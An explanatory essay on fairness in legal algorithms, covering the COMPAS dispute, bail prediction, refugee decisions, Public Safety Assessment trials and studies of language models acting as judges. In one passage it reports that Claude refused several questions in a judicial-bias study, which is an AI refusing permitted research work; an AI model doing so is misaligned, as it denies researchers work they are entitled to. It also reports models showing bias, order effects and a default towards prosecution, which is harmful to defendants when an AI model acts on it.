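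The IRS accepted much of this. In May 2023, its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that black taxpayers may be audited at disproportionate rates, and that it was considering a search for broader tax issues. He later said that the IRS had sharply cut these audits and changed how it selected them, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS had tested two new selection models and moved staff to other audits, but that results weren't yet available. Cutting the number of audits means that fewer black taxpayers are audited, but it doesn't by itself change the ratio between the audit rates of black and other claimants, which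 depends on the new models.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The tax study compares how often the IRS audits each group. Risk scores are harder to judge for fairness, because people can measure their errors in several ways and get opposite answers, as happened with COMPAS in 2016.

In *Machine Bias*, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and two colleagues at ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with a new crime within two years. COMPAS had given a medium or high risk rating to 44.9% of the black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had given a low risk rating to 47.7% of the white defendants who were rearrested, compared with 28.0% of the black ones.

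Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that summer in a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They pointed out that 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk were rearrested. Such a rating therefore implied about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe argued that this property, called predictive parity, showed the score was fair. It also objected that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. About 51% of the black defendants in the data were rearrested, compared with 39% of the white ones.

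Both sides used the same cases, and both sets of percentages were right. But in 2019 Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had made a mistake in preparing its data. It kept some rearrested people whom it should have left out because their two years weren't up, which raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake barely affects ProPublica's main finding, though, because the false positive rate counts only people who were not rearrested.

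### Why a score can't satisfy both sides

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) with an identity that holds for any score with two categories. It uses four quantities for each group:

- *p* is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people who would reoffend whom the score flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in every group.
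- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* would reoffend, and the score correctly flags *pN* × TPR of them. These correct flags are a fraction PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore *pN* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

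FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a score has a PPV and a TPR of 60% in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total (60% of flags are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
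| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The score finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But people in the first group who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as such people in the second. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 10% while keeping PPV at 60%, the designer would have to let the group's TPR fall to 15%, and the score would miss 425 of its 500 reoffenders.

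The same identity reproduces ProPublica's figures. It gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 0.45, for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 0.23, for white defendants.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a parallel result for scores expressed as probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the people who would reoffend have an average score of *x* in both groups, and the others average *y*. If the score is calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate, *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranging gives *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

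These results don't determine which measure a court should use. The false positive rate matters to defendants who would not reoffend, because it is their chance of being flagged anyway. But it can fall without anyone being treated better. If police arrest another 500 people in the first group for trivial offences, and none of them would reoffend or be flagged, the rate falls from 40% to 20%, even though the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged.

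Predictive parity can mislead too. In the invented case with uneven policing, the model's predictions match later arrests in both groups, so it would look fair by a test like Northpointe's, even though it rates one group as twice as risky for the same behaviour. The true base rates are equal in that case, so the conflict between the measures comes from the police records. How far this applies to COMPAS depends on how much of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, which the Broward County data can't show.

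### Repairing the data, the objective or the threshold

Engineers can intervene at three points, the first of which is the data. In the invented policing case, an engineer who knew the recording rates could count each recorded offender in the first group twice and each one in the second group four times. Both groups would then have 200 offenders, the true number. In practice, engineers rarely know these rates. They could instead delete everything that correlates with race, but this would remove even a useful predictor such as age, because black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note.

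The second is the objective, which is normally to find the model with the fewest errors. An engineer can add a constraint, such as rejecting any model whose false positive rates differ between groups by more than two percentage points. Two common constraints are demographic parity, which requires the score to flag the same share of each group, and equalized odds, which requires the same false positive and false negative rates for every group.

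The third is the threshold. A court could leave the scores unchanged and detain white defendants who score 6 or more and black defendants who score 8 or more. This is easy to do and explain, but a white defendant and a black defendant who both score 7 would be treated differently because of their race.

When an American government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a policy that goes no further than necessary. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions made that standard even harder to satisfy. A 1991 federal law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race when hiring. Courts are less strict about sex, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted COMPAS's use of gender in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

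Changing the data or the objective is legally safer than using two thresholds, but it still carries some risk because the engineer has to look at race while building the model. The law professor Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many such steps only remove unfairness from a process, so they aren't preferential treatment that needs special justification. The tax study suggests a way to avoid much of this difficulty. The IRS could search for all underreported tax without knowing anyone's race, and it would have an ordinary reason for doing so.

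### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The main practical objection to these repairs is that constrained scores are less accurate. In a criminal court, this could mean releasing more people who go on to hurt someone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this loss of accuracy is overstated.

They argue that designers can usually find several models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. If so, an agency can choose the least discriminatory one and lose little accuracy. Emily Black and colleagues, whom they cite, want developers to have a duty to look for less discriminatory models.

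Their other argument is about what "accurate" means. They trained models on the COMPAS data with and without a demographic parity constraint, then compared the predictions with rearrests. The constraint cut the number of people wrongly rated high risk from 90 to 3, but raised the number of people rated low risk who were then rearrested from 231 to 421. These figures follow their explanation in words, because their labels for the two kinds of error seem to switch partway through the article.

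By the usual measure, the constrained model does clearly worse, making 87 fewer mistakes of one kind and 190 more of the other. But some rearrests involve people who had done nothing wrong, or only something minor, and a court that wants to prevent serious crime shouldn't count those as mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally, the constrained model does better once at least 52 of the 190 are cases like this. That seems quite possible if the court cares only about violence, but much less likely if it cares about any new crime. Police may also have missed offences by some of the 87, which would raise the number needed.

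Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a good case that the usual figures exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer, but they don't show that there is no loss. Demographic parity corrects the data exactly only if both groups offend equally often, as in the invented case. If the true rates of offending were 20% and 15%, it would overcorrect.

The claim that common models amplify bias rests on a ratio where 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 0.48 for the data and 0.38 for the model. This can happen because a model trained for accuracy predicts the most common outcome among similar people. If 60% of people with a certain record have a high rating, it predicts a high rating for all of them. However, the ratings in this test were COMPAS's own, so the experiment shows what happens when a second model copies COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about models trained on what defendants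 actually did.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Rearrest is a flawed measure of crime, but researchers can count it. Many legal decisions have no later event to check them against. If a judge refuses someone asylum, nobody may ever find out whether that person would have been persecuted at home.

*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) tested whether machine learning could detect unfairness in refugee decisions. It analysed 59,112 Canadian decisions from 1996 to 2022 in three ways. Claimants won protection in 27% of these cases.

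First, they compared success rates, which ranged from 0% to 100% across judges. The overall rate was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012. Women succeeded in 20% of cases and LGBTQ claimants in 12%, compared with an average of 26%. These differences are strong evidence of bias only if the judges heard similar kinds of cases, and they may not have. A judge who hears mostly claims from a safe country will refuse more than one who hears claims from a war zone.

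Next, they used software to group the decisions by similar language. The groups matched the outcomes fairly well, with success rates of 7% in one and 41% in the other, but showed no significant differences by gender, city or year. One reason may be that refusals tend to use the same language about claimants who aren't believable.

Finally, they trained models to predict the outcomes, and the date of the hearing was the most useful predictor. Facts about the claimant, such as gender and age, contributed only 5.6% of one model's predictive power, and the judge's identity was a weak predictor on its own.

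An auditor would therefore report a gender gap using only the first method, but not using only the second. Barale and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can separate bias from lawful discretion. Ordinary fairness measures fit refugee law especially badly because the law makes some group differences relevant. A gay man from a country that imprisons gay men has a stronger claim because he is gay, so equal success rates for gay and straight claimants could mean that judges are ignoring the law.

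The study covers only published decisions, 92% of them from the appeal division, so it can't establish how biased the Canadian system is. It also didn't test every method. If a tribunal assigned cases to judges at random, the mix of cases could not explain large differences in success rates between judges, and researchers could measure how much outcomes depend on the judge. Someone would still have to read the files to find out which judges were applying the law correctly.

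## Whether algorithms are fairer than the judges they would replace

Many American courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so large differences in outcomes between judges must come from the judges themselves. Researchers have used this random assignment to measure how unfair human decisions are and to estimate whether software would do better.

### How much judges differ

Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied US asylum decisions in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), including about 140,000 by immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%.

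Nobody knows how many of these applicants would have faced persecution, but the figures still imply a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose each judge hears 100 applicants, of whom 40 deserve asylum. The first judge accepts 5, so at least 35 people are wrongly refused. The second accepts 88, so at least 48 are wrongly accepted. That makes at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions, and the minimum is the same if the number who deserve asylum is anywhere from 5 to 88. The calculation can't show which judge was closer to the truth, and it assumes that every case has one right answer and that the two judges heard similar cases.

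Such findings are less reliable without random assignment. In a well-known 2011 study of Israeli parole boards, the chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65% after a meal break to almost zero before the next one. Critics pointed out that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last in each session, so hunger may explain much less of the fall than it seems to.

Racial disparity is harder to measure than disparity between judges, because the groups may differ in ways that legitimately affect the decision. New York judges release white defendants more often than black ones, possibly because the two groups miss court at different rates. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull tested this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). They needed to know what share of each group would commit misconduct if everyone were released, but judges release only some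 defendants.

The researchers compared lenient and strict judges to estimate what share of defendants of each race would miss court if everyone were released. In a made-up example, judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of black defendants, and 16%, 18% and 20% of those released miss court. If that trend continued, 22% would miss court when every black defendant was released. The estimates for each race let the researchers compare release rates for black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained.

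### The New York bail simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three colleagues asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than New York City's judges. They used data on more than 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Their model used gradient boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It considered defendants' age, current charge and prior record, but not their race.

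The obvious obstacle was selective labels, since nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. Random assignment gets round part of this problem, as an invented example shows:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar group releases 80, of whom 15 miss court.
2. The researchers use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Since the judge released all 90, the records show what these 10 did. Six of them missed court.
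3. If the court had jailed those 10, it would have released 80 people, and 12 would have missed court.

The strict judge also released 80 people, but 15 of them missed court, so the model does better. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved.

But this method can only simulate making a lenient judge stricter, so it can't test what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jailed. To simulate replacing every judge, the researchers mainly assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They then checked how the results changed if judges had known something that wasn't in the data.

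Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulation cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city would have to choose one or accept a smaller reduction in both. "Crime" is a misleading word here, because the main outcome was failure to appear in court.

The gains came mostly because the judges had trouble recognizing high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because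 it copied their general habits without their inconsistency.

The effect on racial disparity depended on how the researchers used the model. When it ranked defendants by risk alone, black people made up a slightly larger share of those jailed than they did under the judges. When the researchers required equal release rates for each racial group, crime still fell by about 23%. So the simulated court could have reduced both crime and racial disparity, but only by taking race into account, which American law makes difficult.

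Leaving race out of an algorithm's training data doesn't guarantee fairness either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that a machine-learning model trained without data on race still discriminated against black defendants in New York.

### Replacing some decisions or all of them

A judge who jails more people than the model would may care more about missed hearings, or may know something about a defendant that isn't in the records, so she isn't necessarily making a mistake. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data without assuming he knew exactly what judges wanted.

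Rambachan looked for decisions that no consistent preference could explain. For example, a judge who cares strongly about missed hearings might jail everyone whose risk of missing one is above 20%, while a judge who cares less might set the limit at 60%. But neither preference explains releasing people with a 60% risk while jailing otherwise similar people with a 30% risk. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes of this kind, even allowing for their private information.

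The results improved clearly if the algorithm took over only the decisions where judges made such mistakes. If it took over every decision, whether they did depended on how much a missed hearing matters compared with an unnecessary stay in jail. This is a good argument for using the algorithm in some decisions, but a weak one for replacing judges altogether, because in other decisions they may be using information that the algorithm doesn't have.

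Both studies tested models that researchers had built for the purpose, and the tools most courts use are simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a Wisconsin trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, its recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' own decisions did.

Laboratory comparisons don't settle the matter. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online could predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. But the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, which judges rarely do. In studies without this feedback, people did considerably worse. Participants in all these experiments also got a list of relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, lawyers' arguments and impressions of the defendant.

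### Language models as judges

Researchers studying bail can check whether a released defendant came back to court. When a language model decides an appeal or a custody dispute, researchers usually have no such outcome to check, so they change one detail of the case and see whether the decision changes. If a legally irrelevant detail changes the decision, they have found a bias, even without knowing the right answer.

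Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used this approach to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Both decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

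When Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy. The human judges did roughly the opposite, while law students who had done the same experiment behaved more like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but this didn't work.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a case that 61 federal judges had decided. The question was which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but some older models did much worse.

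These results are impressive evidence of consistency, but whether they show fairness depends on what judges are supposed to do. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, contrasts "formalist" judges, who stick to legal rules, with "realist" judges, who also consider fairness or sympathy. A Washington Post column, quoted in the law school's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' sympathy shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom.

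A judge who is lenient because the rule doesn't fit the case is correcting the law, as Aristotle recommended. But leniency out of sympathy for a likeable defendant means treating similar people differently. The war crimes experiment varied the defendant's appeal, not how well the rule fitted, so it is better evidence of favouritism than of individual justice. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have noticed a rule that fitted badly.

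In other experiments, language models have shown human-like biases. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, aiming for ten valid answers to each question. The biases tested were a tendency to rate people as more moral after something bad has happened to them, and "halo effects", in which prestige affects unrelated judgments.

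| Change in the case | Effect on people | Average effect on the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone breaks a student's iPad | Her moral rating rises 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The company accused of discrimination is prestigious | Damages are 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
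| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rises 1.5 points out of 10 | Rises 0.1 to 0.6 points |

The models seem more biased towards victims than people are, and mostly less influenced by prestige. The human figures come from other studies with different cases, so small differences between the human and model figures mean little. Claude refused to answer several of the questions.

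The variation between runs is more worrying. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9. If a court asked such a model only once, the outcome would depend partly on chance, as in Miami. The court could average many answers, which costs much less with a model than with a judge, but this wouldn't remove a bias that all the answers shared.

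### Bias for and against whom?

Larger tests confirm that changing irrelevant details can change a model's decision. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) gave models Chinese criminal cases with altered details, such as the defendant's occupation or the judge's age. It tested 16 models on 177,100 sets of case facts and found widespread inconsistency and bias, according to *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of Korean court tasks.

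In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a realistic Czech divorce case and asked GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 how the parents should divide their time with the children. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2 but kept their jobs, incomes and history the same. The researchers then gave one parent a problem, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence, and ran each combination 20 times.

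GPT-5 nano's gender gap was largest when one parent had repeatedly hurt the other. The table shows the average share of time the model proposed for the violent parent.

| Violent parent | With names | With neutral labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam / Parent1 | 2% | 15% |
| Eve / Parent2 | 22% | 5% |

With names, the violent mother got far more time than the violent father, but without names the father got more, by a smaller margin. The facts of the case were the same, so they can't easily explain the difference.

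The answers varied so much, though, that a few unusual runs could have produced part of the gap. For most other problems, GPT-5 nano treated Adam and Eve much more alike. A depressed Adam's share of the time was 47.5%, for example, and a depressed Eve's was 48.8%. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the patterns differed between models. They tested mostly small, cheap models, which may make sense for studying what people without lawyers use, but the results are a poor guide to what the best models would do in court.

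There is no equally clean test of Czech judges. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, under a law that doesn't mention gender. Some of the gap between mothers and fathers may reflect who had been looking after the children. As defenders of auditing would expect, the model's bias is easier to detect than the judges', but it isn't necessarily larger.

Some legal questions have no correct answer that researchers could look up. For example, the law may require a shop to clean up a spill within a "reasonable" time without saying how long that is. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people and 26 models from six companies about 25 such questions, including how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many days the government can detain an immigrant before deporting them. About half the people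 said what amount was reasonable and the rest said what was ideal, while the models were asked only what was reasonable.

The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less. They also tended to favour the government and companies more than people's answers did, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues describe these patterns as suggestive and want more research. If the patterns hold up, a model could treat every individual identically while applying a standard that suits some groups better than others, and swapping names in a file would not reveal this unfairness. Twelve copies of the same model would also be likely to agree from the start, which would remove the debate that twelve jurors can have about what is reasonable.

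### A default towards prosecution

Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, expected to find racial bias when they used a language model to write memos for prosecutors. They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences, gave the suspects names common among either black or white men, and stated each suspect's race. They also made a second version of each report with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to an unconstitutional search. The model wrote more than 140,000 memos, each with a score for how strongly it recommended charges.

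The scores barely differed by race, but the model recommended prosecution far more often than Pulvino and colleagues thought justified, even in weak cases. If prosecutors followed its recommendations, black people could still suffer more from this harshness because police arrest them more often.

Two features of the experiment weaken its conclusion. First, the memos written for defence lawyers also leaned towards prosecution, but the instructions asked what a defence lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so a memo could predict charges without supporting them. Second, the model responded to some serious flaws. The statistical analysis implies that memos mentioning a legal problem in the reports with the worst flaws would score about 54 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than memos mentioning none in an unaltered report. The problem was partly that the model could miss a flaw, or notice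 a less serious one and recommend charges anyway.

No prosecutors reviewed the same reports, so there was also no human comparison. Prosecutors have their own biases. *Stacking the Charges* (Clark, 2026) found that those in Cook County, Illinois, add more secondary charges in felony cases with black defendants. A harsh model that treated defendants of all races alike might therefore reduce the racial gap while increasing the total number of charges.

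The model that Pulvino and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is now very old. Newer models can be much better at spotting illegal police conduct, at least after training for the task. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained several models on 41,332 police stops that lawyers had reviewed. The best, a version of GPT-4.1, identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy, and with 95% accuracy on the 85% of cases where it was most confident. The lawyers' judgments served as the correct answers, so the model can only be as good as they were. Still, this is direct evidence that a language model trained to look for violations can help protect suspects.

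General-purpose models still have trouble deciding when not to prosecute. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal judgment prediction, the usual benchmark for AI in criminal law, contains only cases that prosecutors have already decided to pursue. It leaves out people whom prosecutors released because the evidence was thin, they had committed no crime, or their offence didn't deserve punishment. The paper reports that leading models did significantly worse on decisions about whether to prosecute than on the standard benchmark. A model can look accurate because nobody has tested it on innocent people, which is another version of the selective labels problem.

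### Winning by having the better advocate

Judges should listen to arguments, but a party shouldn't win just because it can afford a better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how well language models strike this balance. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, wrote arguments for each side. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen pair of arguments to 20 AI "judges", which were models from several companies with different reasoning settings.

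Each advocate argued both sides of the cases equally often on average, so it should have won about half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. For the large commercial models, that range was about 66% to 79%.

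This could be a good sign, since an advocate might win by finding a legal point that the other missed, which is what lawyers are supposed to do. To check, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. This helped them, though only a little, so legal content seems to have mattered. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o poorly, but two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments did not. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, where guessing would have given about 90, so they are hardly a reliable standard either.

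The order of the arguments should never decide a case, so it is a clearer test. When the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the share of trials in which the AI judges changed their decision ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model tested, to 58% for a small version of GPT-5 that did little reasoning. A court could run every case in both orders and send those with conflicting results to a person. At Gemini's rate, that would be about one hard case in nine.

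Being hard to persuade doesn't necessarily make a judge better. The small GPT-5 model looked the least persuadable, but apparently only because it didn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. When it received only an argument against its original answer, it changed that answer in 82% of trials.

According to Scottish Legal News' *Study*, the researchers worry that AI judges could favour people with better lawyers or more sophisticated AI tools. Human judges may do so too. In *Refugee Roulette*, asylum seekers with lawyers won about 46% of their cases, compared with 16% for those without, although lawyers may have chosen the stronger cases. Suttle and Lillis's experiment included no human judges, so it can't show whether replacing them would increase or reduce this advantage.

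*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models aren't yet fit for judges' chambers. It distinguishes whether a model gives stable answers from whether those answers measure what the court needs to know. Swapping the order of arguments tests stability. It is harder to test whether the answers measure the right thing, because a model could give the same wrong answer every time, and in a split appeal even the experts disagree about what counts as wrong.

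Some of the work leading up to a ruling, however, does have a correct answer. *TriBench-Ko* tests whether models can summarise a judgment, choose relevant precedents, identify the legal issues and connect evidence to claims. Its items come from real Korean cases, and three attorneys checked the answers. Across 13 models, a major weakness was failing to notice when something legally important was missing. A judge who relies on an AI summary may never learn about a tenant's best defence if the summary leaves it out.

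## What changes when judges are given a risk score

Most courts that use a risk score leave the decision to a judge, so the score can make bail or sentencing fairer only if it changes what judges decide. Studies in several American states, including two randomised trials, have tested whether it does.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment at the first hearing after an arrest. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021).

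The nine factors are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, past misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed hearings in the last two years, older missed hearings, and any past sentence to jail or prison. Different combinations of these produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, a score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag for violence, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*.

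Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old woman for shoplifting. She has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and she missed a hearing last year. Under the published weights, the calculation goes like this:

1. For missing court, she gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. Four points convert to a score of 4.
2. For a new arrest, she gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. Five points also convert to a score of 4.
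3. She has too few points to trigger the violence flag.
4. A local table turns the scores into a recommendation. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, two scores of 4 put her at risk level 4, one below the top.

If she had attended last year's hearing, both scores would be 3 and she would be at level 2. After the first three steps produce a prediction, the fourth applies a policy. Local officials choose the table and decide what happens to people at each level, so the same woman could get different recommendations in two cities.

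### The Wisconsin trial

PBS Wisconsin followed one bail decision in Dane County in 2018. A man facing several misdemeanor charges had missed court once before. The court commissioner thought it was a close call, but followed the risk assessment's recommendation to release him on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. Two months later, the man came to court with his family and had not been arrested again. About two months after that, he broke his promise. One case can't show whether the recommendation was good, which is why the county agreed to test the risk assessment in a trial.

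Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in which a clerk numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge got a printout with the risk scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. Otherwise the judge decided without it. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

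Random assignment helps with the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people. Judges without the score release 540 people who then behave well, and judges with it release 560. Because people were assigned at random, each half should contain about the same number who would behave well if released. The judges with the score must therefore have imposed needless cash bail on about 20 fewer people, although nobody can identify them individually.

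*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. It found no significant change in judges' errors, whether measured by missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. The result was the same for white and non-white defendants, and for men and women. Imai and colleagues had earlier found tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards risky men, but little effect on racial differences.

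In this trial, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases and judges who never saw it agreed in 69.9%, so showing it changed roughly one decision in 18, on balance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, which makes the tool look more influential than it was, because judges agreed with it about as often without seeing it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that the tool alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges' own decisions, especially for non-white defendants. This estimate is less certain because, when the tool recommended release but the judge required bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible cases. They also tried counting a needless cash bail as anywhere from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times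 as bad as a missed hearing or a new crime. The tool was never clearly better than the judges. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when given the same inputs, though this is weak evidence about today's models.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, similarly finds that the score changed some decisions but did not significantly change new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Among people who scored 5 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't.

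Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the tool predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) also found that the tool had poor accuracy in predicting missed hearings, though it had fair accuracy in predicting new arrests. It predicted both better for white people than for Native Americans.

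The second is that bail made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented very little misconduct by changing who had to pay bail.

The trial may also understate the tool's effect, because the same judges handled both the cases with a score and the cases without one. A judge who sees the score in every second case may start to think the same way about the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such changes in judges' responses could bias a trial's results.

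### Stricter judges in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial of the same tool, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Unlike in the first trial, judges made the first decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The table, calculated from the two trials' published counts, shows how often judges required cash bail or something stricter.

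| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool advised release without payment | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Tool advised something stricter | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

In Dane County, the recommendations made judges more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and the two effects cancelled out. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the tool, so nearly all the changes were towards leniency. The share of people released without having to pay rose from about 18% to 24%. The share arrested again within two years was about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

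This is better evidence for the tool than the Wisconsin result. It supports the claim by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research that courts can use the score to release more people without endangering the public. But "released" here means only that the judge didn't require payment. Some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, such as a hold by immigration officers. Even with the score, Utah judges required payment from most of the people the tool recommended releasing without payment.

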